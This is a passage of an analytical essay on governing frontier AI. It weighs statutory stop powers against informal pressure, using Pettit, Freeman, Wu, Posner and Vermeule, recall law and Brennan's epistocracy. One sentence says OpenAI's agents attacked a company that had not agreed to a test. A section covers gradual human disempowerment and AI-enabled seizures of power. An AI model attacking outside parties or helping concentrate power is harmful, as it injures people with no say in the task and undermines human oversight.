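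By the end of November Amodei wanted a statute, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines one based on five principles, including compulsory testing and embedded evaluators. Regulators would have a formal power to block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Except for safety work, a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants these rules to be compulsory because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

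But an American statute cannot make a Chinese company comply. If B is in China, the law puts A in the worst box in the table. This is why President Trump refused to slow down, and China's government dismissed the September appeals as coming from a "Cold War playbook" (TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*).

How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends on how far Chinese developers rely on American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if their developers could not follow so closely. Chinese companies train on the answers of American models, buy training data cheaply once it is a few months old, and adopt methods that others have already shown to work, so they have less to copy when American developers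 slow down. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that holding back releases might not shrink it at all.

There is little evidence behind these figures. They may also go out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users, and Anthropic's early evidence suggests that this has cut the data copiers can collect by 90–99%. If hiding the reasoning keeps working, Chinese developers will fall further behind, but an American slowdown will slow them less.

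The objection therefore limits how long a national stop can last but doesn't rule out shorter ones. A wait of 60 to 90 days fits easily within a lead of six or seven months. Each much more capable model would trigger a new wait, so the delays could add up, although a company could keep using its older models for research in the meantime. A stop of a year or more would probably need China's agreement.

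### Arbitrary power

The competition argument would be much weaker if developers could be trusted to restrain themselves. An argument from the philosopher Philip Pettit would not be, because it applies even to those who use their power well.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will. He argues that a slave is unfree even if his kindly master never gives him an order, because the master could interfere whenever he liked, so the slave has to watch his moods and stay in his favour. Many philosophers have instead thought that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, a standard by which this slave would be free.

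Someone can interfere with you without dominating you. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit imagines giving someone the key to your drinks cupboard, with instructions to return it only at a day's notice. If you ask for the key at once and he refuses, he interferes with you, but on terms that you control. Pettit thinks that laws can likewise restrict citizens without dominating them, provided that the citizens share control of the laws and can contest how officials apply them. Someone who loses under such a system can attribute the loss to bad luck rather than to an official's ill will.

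Pettit was not writing about AI, but his account supports an argument for formal oversight rights:

1. People are unfree if they are subject to a power that they cannot contest, even if its holder treats them well.
2. Whoever can run, change or withdraw a powerful AI system at will has such a power over the people it affects.
3. Those people can contest the power only if a public rule limits its use and an independent body will hear their complaints.
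4. The law should therefore fix who may inspect, correct, stop and restart such a system, and on what grounds.

The argument applies to officials as well as developers. Fortune (2026) described the US government as restricting and selectively releasing frontier models that summer "with few rules or transparency". A business that lost access in the June suspension had no published standard it could appeal to.

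The second premise is too broad when applied to ordinary customers. No developer has much power over a programmer who can switch to a competing model in an afternoon. But a job applicant cannot choose which model reads her application, and the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July had not agreed to take part in the test. Pettit's account gives outsiders like these a stronger claim to legal protection than it gives most paying users.

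A statute can also create the kind of power that Pettit condemns. If Congress let an official stop any model he thought dangerous, his power would be formal and binding, but he could use it as he pleased. He could even use it against companies that criticised him, which would be a form of political capture. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei's November essay discussed aligning AI at length but didn't discuss aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, similarly told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that government oversight of AI companies may make it harder for a company to seize power, but also makes it easier for officials to abuse theirs.

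Thomas Simpson raises a deeper objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Laws restrain the powerful only because enough people uphold them. If those people joined together, they could interfere with anyone they liked, so it seems that no law could free anybody from domination. Pettit replies that people who merely could combine are not yet an agent with power over anyone. That is a reasonable reply when the people are millions of scattered citizens, but it is less reassuring when they are a minister, a regulator and a large developer who already talk to each other every week.

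Pettit's account therefore supports power that people can contest, and a law helps only if it lets them contest it. South Korea's Article 60 partly does this, because it makes imminent harm the trigger and lets a company refuse for good cause, but it gives the company's users nothing comparable. Informal pressure seldom provides even these protections. For example, when the White House asked for GPT-5.6 to be delayed, disappointed customers had nothing to challenge.

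### Unequal access

An official who governs by request still has to learn about problems from somebody, and some people get a hearing much more easily than others.

In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s, the political scientist Jo Freeman described women's liberation groups that had rejected leaders and formal rules in order to be more equal. She argued that no group stays without a structure for long. In these groups, friends who talked to each other between meetings came to make the decisions. Other members couldn't find out how to join this circle, and they couldn't vote it out because officially it did not exist. Journalists also picked articulate women as spokeswomen for the movement, which had no way of dismissing them because it had never chosen them.

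Oversight of frontier AI in 2026 had some of these features. The June suspension began with a remark by Amazon's chief executive to officials on a call about something else. A school that found the same flaw probably would not have reached the Treasury Secretary that day. Six technology executives signed the president's accord on super intelligence when he presented it in September. The guests who did not sign included the heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Newspapers treated the same few executives, who were also unelected, as the people who would decide how fast AI should advance.

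Even if the well-connected give good advice, their greater influence is objectionable on Niko Kolodny's account. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a complaint against being placed below others in a social hierarchy, whatever results the hierarchy produces. He uses this idea to explain the value of democracy. When some people have more opportunity than others to influence decisions that bind everyone, they stand above the rest, and giving everyone an equal opportunity prevents this.

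A third argument takes its premises from Freeman and Kolodny. Informal influence over AI developers depends on money, contacts and publicity, which people have in very unequal amounts. Decisions to stop or restart a powerful system can affect almost everyone, and nobody should have less say in them just because they are poor or unknown. A legislature that citizens elect on equal terms, and a right of complaint that any of them can use, would distribute influence more evenly, so the law should specify who makes these decisions.

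Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that affected people should have a right to take part in governing AI. They warn that participation is only token when organisers invite people but give them no say in the decision. They put consumers at the bottom of their scale of involvement because filling in an optional survey changes very little.

Rich companies also lobby legislators, and critics of the pacing essays said they were watching this happen. The American Conservative predicted a cartel that would benefit Anthropic and burden its smaller competitors, and Vice President JD Vance compared the companies' appeals for regulation to a Trojan horse. The complaint about small companies is weaker against Amodei's November outline, which would cover only frontier developers. But today's leading companies would still help write the rules for any company that later catches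 up.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion about law. He thinks Amodei's proposals all happen to suit Anthropic, and he doubts that evaluators will stay independent if they sit beside engineers who earn five times as much, because many would end up applying for jobs at the company. If the company matched its engineers' pay, the evaluators would depend on it for their income. Anthropic has already hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. Karpf points out that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He therefore wants the state to enforce oversight and the industry to have no part in designing it.

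Lobbying over a statute is at least easier to see and oppose than lobbying an official in private. Everyone can read the bill, and rivals and campaigners can propose amendments, whereas a phone call to an official may leave no trace. But a company that wins a favourable clause may benefit from it for decades, while a favour from an official may end when that official leaves office. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that companies can comply with a law on paper. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's statute and keeps another that it takes more seriously.

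Freeman thought formal rules could stop informal circles from having complete control, but she did not expect the rules to abolish them. It would be unwise to expect more of AI legislation. Even this limited effect depends on who receives the rights. If a statute gives a stop power only to a minister, the minister will keep consulting the same people. The argument therefore more clearly supports giving affected people a legal right to request a stop and receive a reasoned answer than giving the government another power.

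### Fading leverage

People without powerful friends can still influence companies and governments if enough of them strike, shop elsewhere or refuse to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that AI may slowly take this ability away. Economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy. But they also need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. As AI systems take over these tasks, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want, even if no AI system rebels. The paper compares a state that relies on AI in this way to one that lives on oil revenue, which needs less tax from its citizens and tends to be less responsive to them.

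Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. For instance, companies that need few workers may use their wealth to weaken legislation, and the weaker laws may let them replace still more workers.

The argument for legal rights adds a point about timing:

1. Workers, customers and taxpayers have informal influence because they can withhold something that a company or government needs.
2. AI will make much of what they can withhold less necessary.
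3. A legal right does not depend in the same way on its holder's economic value. A pensioner's vote counts as much as an engineer's.
4. People can obtain legal rights more easily while they still have something to bargain with.
5. They should therefore secure oversight rights in law before their leverage fades.

OpenAI's employees brought back their chief executive in 2023 by threatening to resign, which worked because the company could not run without them. The threat would have been much weaker if AI agents could have kept the company running. Hadshar describes labour as something valuable that nobody can take from people, even by locking them up. Anyone who wants to run a giant company or stage a coup needs many people to go along with it, and she expects large AI workforces to remove that restraint.

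There are early signs inside AI companies that automation could weaken workers' bargaining power. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges. Anthropic's engineers have not lost bargaining power in the same proportion, because they still decide what to build and judge whether it works. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to add more than 100 others, which suggests that it still needs them. The evidence about taxpayers and consumers is weaker and consists mainly of reasoning about what would happen if machines could do nearly all work. Hadshar also allows that AI tools might help large groups organise and so give the majority more influence than it has now.

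The third premise is the weakest. A court order has force because police, officials and companies act on it, and they may stop doing so if nobody can punish them for ignoring it. Hadshar imagines a United States that still holds elections, but where small groups in the parties pick the candidates with the help of AI systems run by large technology companies. Voters without jobs support whoever offers the best handouts, and a few oligarchs decide everything else. Citizens keep the right to vote, but it has almost no effect. She also argues that existing checks on power evolved to work at human speed and may not restrain organisations whose AI workforces act much faster. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told The Indian Express that regulation is not enough and called for an indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development.

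If people lose nearly all their economic and political leverage, this objection is probably right, and a statute will not protect them. It is less persuasive about the next few years. To remove a legal right, a government has to repeal it openly or visibly stop enforcing it, and either warns people while they can still react. With a strike threat, workers may not notice that it has lost its force until the strike fails.

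Some legal rights can also help preserve the leverage they depend on. Hadshar favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems, so that one branch can still check another. Similarly, an agency's right to inspect would last longer if the agency had its own computers, capable models and trained staff than if it had to ask the developer what its system does. Legislators who accept the argument therefore have reason to secure these resources along with the right to order a stop, and to do so while developers still need workers, customers and public consent.

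## The case for informal influence

A legislature may not know which oversight rights to write into a statute when the technology changes every few months. In *Agency Threats*, Columbia law professor Tim Wu (2011) argued that while an industry is new and the facts are unclear, officials may do better to warn companies than to make rules for them. He disagreed with most legal scholars, who regard government by warning as an abuse because it lets an agency avoid the public consultation and court review that come with a formal rule.

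### Threats in place of rules

Wu argues that an agency that could not threaten anyone would have two bad options. It could make binding law at once, on poor information, and the law would probably last a long time. Or it could leave the industry alone and give up any public say in it during what may be its most important years. A warning avoids both mistakes because it changes what companies do now, and the agency can drop it later if it turns out to be wrong. Wu doesn't extend the argument to settled industries, where an agency usually knows enough to write a rule.

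Wu counts a statement as a threat only if the agency tells companies what it wants and gives some warning that it may act if they refuse. *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law* (Jerry Brito, 2014) examines two of Wu's examples. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote to 78 retailers that it suspected of selling rayon as bamboo. In 2004 Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers in a speech to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including their customers' freedom to use the applications they liked. The next year the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. The company paid $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

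Frontier AI fits Wu's conditions well. The European Union wrote detailed duties for high-risk systems but had to postpone them before they took effect. AEI's *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* argues that Congress cannot keep up with new technology and the agencies it delegates to are overwhelmed, so informal and experimental arrangements already fill the gap. Requests also work quickly. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, nobody first had to settle which statute applied.

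Brito thinks Wu offers a false choice, because an agency that lacks facts can look for them through public inquiries, workshops and staff investigations, and American law already allows emergency rulemaking. An agency that knows too little to write a rule may also know too little to decide what to threaten. Brito finds no sign that the FTC had evidence against the retailers it sent warning letters to. Wu considers it an advantage of such letters that they can stop a suspicious practice before the agency has established the facts.

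Which of them is right about AI depends on how long the restriction lasts. If officials have some reason to think that a new model could help people break into hospitals' computers, a two-week pause while somebody checks is a small burden compared with the possible harm, and a formal inquiry would take far too long. In Brito's own example, the FCC opened its inquiry in 2007 and made its rule in 2010. But ignorance is a poor reason for a restriction that lasts a year, because by then officials have had time to find out whether the model is dangerous.

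In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, the legal scholar Nathan Cortez (2014) also worries about what happens to threats as they age. In the late 1980s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on informal guidance of the kind Wu recommends for computerised medical devices, then left it in place while computers changed completely. By Cortez's account, the guidance became outdated and did more harm than good. He argues that a weak first position tends to become permanent, because it usually takes a tragedy to make an agency revisit it. He thinks agencies can experiment with the timing of rules instead, and that if they do use threats, they should soon follow them with binding law.

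His model is the FCC, which turned Powell's speech into enforceable regulations. The example is less encouraging than he suggests. The binding rules came six years after the speech, and only after a federal appeals court held earlier that year that the FCC had no authority to enforce its policy against the cable company Comcast. Brito cites the same events as a case of an agency enforcing an edict that was never law. Six years is also a very long time in AI, given that ChatGPT did not exist six years before the end of 2026.

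Cortez's objection is still a good one, and it narrows Wu's conclusion. Officials can sensibly use a warning during the months in which they learn what a new model does, but it needs an end date, after which they either make a rule or drop the demand. However, frontier AI may stay uncertain for as long as it keeps improving, so officials who wait for the industry to settle could go on governing by threat indefinitely.

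### What outsiders can see of a threat

Officials can also use threats to get what the law would not give them. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) describes how Congress defeated two copyright bills, SOPA and PIPA, and large internet companies later adopted some of the bills' provisions voluntarily under official pressure. In recent American examples from *The New Jawboning* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026), the FTC sent Apple and the main credit card networks letters warning that their practices might be unfair or deceptive, and the FCC threatened holders of broadcast licences.

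Outsiders cannot see most of this pressure while it is happening. Álvarez Ugarte reviewed the 92 events from 2021 that a federal trial court described in the litigation that became *Murthy v. Missouri*, the case about official pressure on social media platforms. They included 51 emails, 14 meetings and two calls, and only 23 were public announcements. Nearly three-quarters of the known contacts were private, and outsiders learned of them only because somebody sued. Serious critics say the court misrepresented what officials wrote, but that matters much less for counting private messages than for deciding whether the officials broke the law.

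He would allow such pressure to continue. Officials always speak with the power of the state behind them, and conversations with companies are an ordinary part of making policy. But he proposes that officials keep records of these contacts and disclose them regularly. This would answer much of the objection without slowing officials down much, since they can send a request just as quickly if it will later become public. Disclosure might make developers less frank about flaws in their models, though a rule could delay publication of technical details.

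### Politics as the real restraint

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that elections and public opinion restrain American presidents, while statutes, courts and Congress hardly do. Their argument challenges Wu's critics, who want officials to act through law because they expect law to restrain them.

Posner and Vermeule argue against relying on law mainly because judges and legislators learn what is happening later than the president does and cannot act as fast. In a crisis, Congress typically gives the president new powers after the event. The statutes meant to govern the executive contain so many exceptions and loose standards that officials can nearly always find a way to do what they want. As evidence, Posner and Vermeule point out that court orders account for less than 4% of detainee releases from Guantánamo Bay.

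Presidents nonetheless need the public to trust them. Voters cannot see whether a president means well, so a well-meaning president has a reason to take steps that a badly motivated one would find too damaging to his aims. He might appoint members of the other party, publish information, or hand a decision to an independent commission. Each time, he gives up some control now to gain credibility he can use later. The authors think that even presidents who cannot run again care about their place in history. According to Law & Liberty, they also consider the widespread fear of dictatorship unjustified and harmful.

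If this argument is right, a carefully drafted statute on stopping AI systems would do little to constrain the officials who apply it, and it would be better to rely on voters and the press. The same mechanism might work on developers. A chief executive who lets outside evaluators into the company, or delays a profitable model, may be making a sacrifice to earn trust, much as a president does.

Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, answers with an example from the financial crisis. On 25 September 2008, after the bank Lehman Brothers had failed, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and begged for legislation. He believed he needed a statute, even though the executive understood this highly technical emergency far better than Congress did. Posner and Vermeule would expect a president's officials to act alone in those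 conditions. Huq adds that Congress stopped President Obama from emptying Guantánamo by attaching conditions to spending bills.

He then takes apart the idea that credibility can replace law:

- It works on the wrong people. Only a president who already means well will give up power to prove it, so the restraint is weakest when the public most needs it.
- A president wants to be trusted largely because Congress might otherwise refuse him money or legal authority. If law really put no limits on him, he would have much less use for trust.
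- Trust gained in one area can pay for abuse in another. A president might give up control over which foreign governments to recognise, and then use the goodwill to send suspects to countries that torture.
- Some abuses are popular. The internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War had broad support, and a president anxious to please the public would have had no reason to prevent it.

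Huq doesn't claim that law always works. He concludes that law and politics make each other more effective. His evidence that presidents achieve few of the items on their agendas is weaker than his other points, because it mainly shows that they need Congress to pass new laws, and is weaker evidence that existing laws stop them from acting. His second objection is the most damaging, and it also applies to AI companies. A developer cares about its reputation because somebody could refuse it something it needs, such as a contract, a licence or new staff, so a bad reputation does little harm to a developer that nobody can refuse.

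The disputes of 2026 give both sides some support. Officials stretched an export law to withdraw two models, and the law did not constrain them, as Posner and Vermeule would predict. But a judge struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which public criticism had not achieved.

### Whether a legal standard makes companies complacent

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that legal duties could make AI companies less careful. He was speaking to Reason for *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* about the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would require developers to maintain the ability to restrict, slow, suspend or shut down their models and let the government order a shutdown. He says companies tend to meet a regulatory standard but not exceed it. In his view, the public then gets "a sort of false baseline of safety",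 and companies that used to compete on safety stop doing so.

Suppose three developers have safety scores of 2, 5 and 9, and a new law requires at least 5. If Thierer is right, the best developer sees no reason to pay for more than the law demands and drops to 5. The worst has to rise to 5. The average falls from about 5.3 to 5, so the industry as a whole has become slightly less safe. (The numbers are invented.)

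Whether the public should mind depends on which developers could cause a disaster. If any of them could, the law has helped considerably, because the most careless company has improved from 2 to 5. But if the company that dropped from 9 to 5 also has by far the most capable model, the law may have made a disaster more likely. Thierer's argument is therefore strongest when the leading developer is also the most careful and regulators set the standard well below its existing practice.

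There is also some evidence against Thierer's premise. A company that stopped at the legal minimum would not keep the second, more serious safety framework that Mowshowitz says Anthropic has. But one company that advertises its caution is not a fair sample, and Thierer could answer that others will keep only the framework the law requires.

The objection also applies to some oversight rights more than others. A duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism sets a standard, and a company might well build the cheapest mechanism that passes inspection. The objection is weaker against a power to order a halt, which does not give companies a minimum standard to aim for in the same way. Thierer opposes that power for other reasons: he doubts that the government could use it quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and he thinks it would be dangerous in the wrong hands. As an example of the harm safety rules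 can do, he cites the American drone industry, which lost to China after years of approvals and paperwork. Those rules required approval before use, so the example is a stronger argument against licensing AI models than against being able to switch one off.

### What customers, insurers and investors can do

Thierer's argument depends on companies competing on safety without being forced to, and Amodei says they do. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's account of a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure makes its rivals copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

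This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is one chief executive's recollection. Mowshowitz, who likes the idea, points out that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so its rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about it. His larger complaint is that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to set an example, which encourages everyone else to develop AI faster. He also thinks the standard at the top is still far too low.

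Staff have applied pressure more directly. In July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter calling for a capacity to pace AI development, and Anthropic endorsed the letter, as Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records. Anthropic slowed some of its work within months. But Amodei and several other co-founders had signed the letter, so this is weak evidence that employees forced a reluctant management to change course.

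Customers can press developers for safety by choosing another supplier or writing safety conditions into a contract. In the clearest 2026 example of customer pressure, however, the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two of its limits. Large customers want a reliable product that follows instructions. This will often favour safety, because they don't want an agent that deletes their files, but it gives them much less reason to care about harm to people outside the contract.

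Insurers could in principle do better, since they pay when outsiders sue. An insurer can charge a careless developer more, require tests before offering cover, or refuse to insure it. But an insurer whose policy limit is $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $500 million or $500 billion, so it has no financial reason to guard against the worst cases in particular. A developer rich enough to do without insurance can also ignore an insurer's terms. It is hard to find public evidence that insurers have made a frontier developer hold anything back.

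Investors have the most influence and, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, have used it to reward speed. They cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those commitments run for years, and a company has to keep selling better models to pay for them. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow it relative to its competitors, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out.

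### A six-week delay and a call from Paris

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model from November to January, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors did not punish the company for its caution, but the rise is weak evidence that they approved of it. Tech Trenches, a critical blog, notes that a major provider of stock indexes was adding Anthropic at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

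The delay is probably the best example so far of a developer restraining itself without being ordered to. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted it, that the company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable.

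Outsiders cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. The delay was not new, because the company's prospectus had already told investors in October that it was putting off a training run by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This is a little awkward for the case for informal influence, since the best reason to believe in a voluntary pause comes from securities law.

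In Posner and Vermeule's terms, a gesture earns trust if a badly motivated person would lose too much by making it. Anthropic may not have given up much by waiting, because Claude Fable 5.2 had come out three weeks earlier and gave it a new product to sell in the meantime. An earlier sacrifice looks larger. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead.

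The six-week pause may also have delayed dangerous capabilities very little. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone them by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and all of its rivals' work continue in the meantime. This figure is a forecast from a model and could easily be wrong by several times, though even a delay ten times as long would be less than a month.

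The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In a passage that a reader quotes on the group's blog, it also says that the US government could already require American companies to pace their work, with little time to set it up. These views may make the group quicker to judge voluntary measures inadequate, but the direction of its estimate is hard to dispute, because a company that pauses one part of its work for six weeks does not delay the next generation of AI by a full six weeks.

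Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint in September about earlier temporary slowdowns. He told Fortune that the slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and had not yet put serious preventive controls in place.

Joint promises by companies could answer part of this complaint. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to alert each other to serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Each signatory can therefore decide for itself when testing is appropriate. The United States, China,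 Google and Meta did not sign, so the companies that did still have to compete with others that have not made these promises.

The alerts may be the most useful part. A company loses little by warning others about a dangerous fault, and the others gain information they would not otherwise have. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also see some value in starting this way. They describe three steps: a company publishes who can stop its systems, a contract then gives an outsider the power to stop them, and a law makes the arrangement binding. They point out that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks and became binding by statute only later. The Paris Call has not yet reached the second step.

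### Requests with a power behind them

Defenders of informal influence can point to industries where companies do what officials ask year after year. Álvarez Ugarte cites research that finds official pressure effective in fields as different as electricity prices, textiles and pension funds. The pressure may have worked in those cases because officials could have done something worse to the companies.

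Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite built a theory of regulation on this possibility in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured an agency's methods as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base because the agency uses it most, followed by warnings, fines, prosecution, and finally the suspension or withdrawal of a company's licence. The agency starts at the bottom with everyone and moves up only when a company refuses to cooperate. Well-meaning companies never face the upper levels, and the others know that the agency can use them. Álvarez Ugarte notes that talking to companies appears essential to the scheme, since that is how the state shows it is willing to escalate.

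A stop power at the top of such a pyramid is a reserve power. Officials seldom use it, but having it makes companies more likely to do as officials ask. Suppose that pausing a model would cost a developer $10 million, and that being ordered to stop would cost it $40 million. If the developer sees a 50% chance that refusing a request will lead to an order, its expected cost of refusing is $20 million, so it pauses. At a 20% chance, the expected cost is $8 million, so it carries on. The request works as long as the developer puts the chance of an order above 25%. If no official has the power to give one, the chance is zero, and the developer will pause only if it has some other reason to. The example also shows how Cortez's stale threats lose their force, because the developer lowers its estimate each year that officials complain and do nothing.

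American food recalls offer a rough test of informal influence. Until 2011 the FDA could ask companies to recall contaminated food but could order recalls only of infant formula. The Food Safety Modernization Act then let it order recalls of other foods, provided it first gave the company a chance to act voluntarily. The health department's inspector general counted 1,557 food recalls between October 2012 and May 2015, none of which the FDA had ordered. In 2013 the agency sent notices offering the chance to act voluntarily to a maker of pet treats and a maker of dietary supplements, and both recalled their products. It first ordered a recall in April 2018, from a company whose kratom, a herbal product, was contaminated with salmonella.

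These counts fit the pyramid, but they don't prove that the new power led companies to recall products. Food companies also recalled many products before 2011, because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity and because the agency could already go to court to have contaminated food seized. The power to order a recall probably mattered most with the few companies that hesitated. It also didn't make recalls quick. The inspector general's staff examined 30 of the recalls, not chosen at random, and found that they began an average of 57 days after the agency learned of the hazard.

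The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has been able to order car recalls for decades, but it almost never has to; manufacturers begin hundreds of recalls a year themselves. In early 2023 it asked Tesla to recall about 363,000 cars because of faults in their driver-assistance software. Tesla said it disagreed with the agency's analysis but recalled the cars anyway, presumably because it was thinking about what would happen if it refused.

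Some companies refuse such requests. In the same year, the agency asked ARC Automotive to recall some 67 million airbag parts, and ARC said no. The agency then had to begin the formal procedure for ordering a recall, which includes published findings and a public hearing, and it still had not finished more than a year later.

Recalls therefore support informal influence backed by formal power, but they are poor evidence for leaving officials without any. Officials get most of what they want by asking because they could issue an order if a company refused. ARC's refusal also shows that a company considers how long an order would take. An airbag part changes little during a legal dispute, but an AI developer could release several new models in that time. For their requests to carry much weight with such a developer, officials would need a power they could use within hours, with the hearing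 held afterward.

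## Competence as a limit on political power

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks that nobody should hold political power over others unless they are fit to use it, and that this rules out many voters. He defends epistocracy, a political system that gives more formal power to people with more relevant knowledge. Modern democracies are already slightly epistocratic, since they deny children the vote on grounds of competence.

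### From the jury to the electorate

*The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan, 2011) begins with three imaginary juries. The first ignores the trial and convicts the defendant. The second pays some attention but convicts because of wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories. The third is Christian and convicts a Muslim for his religion. All three later admit how they decided. Brennan thinks that the defendant has no duty to accept such a verdict, and that a government acts unjustly if it knowingly enforces one.

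He generalises from these cases to the competence principle. It is unjust to use force or threats of force to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to alter their prospects in life significantly, in either of two situations:

- The body that decides is "incompetent or morally unreasonable".
- The body decides "in an incompetent and morally unreasonable way".

The jury examples show that Brennan considers either fault sufficient, despite the "and" in the second clause, since the ignorant jury need not be prejudiced. He leaves the meaning of "morally unreasonable" to whichever theory of reasonableness is correct. He has also described the requirement as a requirement to use power in good faith.

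The principle concerns how people decide, not whether they reach the right answer. Brennan imagines a doctor who lets a witch doctor choose a drug by reading the letters in alphabet soup. The doctor wrongs the patient even if the soup spells the right drug, because the method exposes the patient to undue risk. The principle also applies to each decision separately, so a jury's record of careful judgments does not justify convicting the next defendant carelessly.

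The argument then moves from juries to voters:

1. People have a right not to have high-stakes decisions forced on them by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body.
2. Governments force high-stakes decisions on people, who cannot simply walk away. Bad monetary policy, for example, can turn a recession into a depression.
3. Voters choose who governs, so they share in this power over others.
4. Many voters are ignorant, irrational or morally unreasonable about politics.
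5. Universal suffrage therefore violates the right in the first step.

The victims of careless voting include the minority who voted carefully, as well as children and resident foreigners, who had no vote. Brennan rejects the reply that voters only govern themselves. In an electorate of *n* people, each voter holds 1/*n* of the formal power over everyone else, and he thinks even this small share needs justification.

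A more serious reply is that a large electorate may decide well even if most of its members know nothing. Suppose 200 informed voters all support the better of two candidates, while 9,800 ignorant voters choose at random. The random votes nearly cancel out, and the better candidate wins about 98% of the time. But this depends on the ignorant voters having no shared bias. If they favor the worse candidate by just 51% to 49%, she leads by 196 votes among them on average, which almost cancels the 200 informed votes. Brennan cites research by Bryan Caplan and Scott Althaus which suggests that uninformed voters share biases, particularly about economics. He doesn't claim to have proved how common incompetence is, so the fourth step remains an empirical claim that could be wrong for a particular country or election.

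### Why Brennan thinks an exam is the smaller wrong

Brennan would make voters pass an exam on basic social science and the candidates, much like a driving test. He expects an objection from David Estlund, a philosopher who defends democracy but accepts much of Brennan's case. Estlund holds that any basis for distributing political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view, which roughly means all reasonable ones.

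A voter exam would probably not meet this requirement. Reasonable people can agree that some voters are incompetent but disagree about where to draw the line. Brennan gives the example of Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but follows the advice of her well-informed sister. She may vote well but would fail the exam. People could also dispute the choice of questions. Someone who thinks that one candidate threatens civil liberties may reasonably deny that a voter needs to understand economics to vote well in that election.

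Brennan accepts for the sake of argument that an exam would be unjust for these reasons, but he thinks universal suffrage is worse. Voting ages also fail Estlund's requirement, since some 17-year-olds would vote better than many adults, yet this is not a terrible injustice. Brennan considers a well-run exam about as unjust as a voting age, and universal suffrage about as unjust as a policy of enforcing verdicts by juries that everyone knows to be incompetent. Enforcing such verdicts is clearly worse than setting a voting age, so he concludes that the exam is less unjust than universal suffrage.

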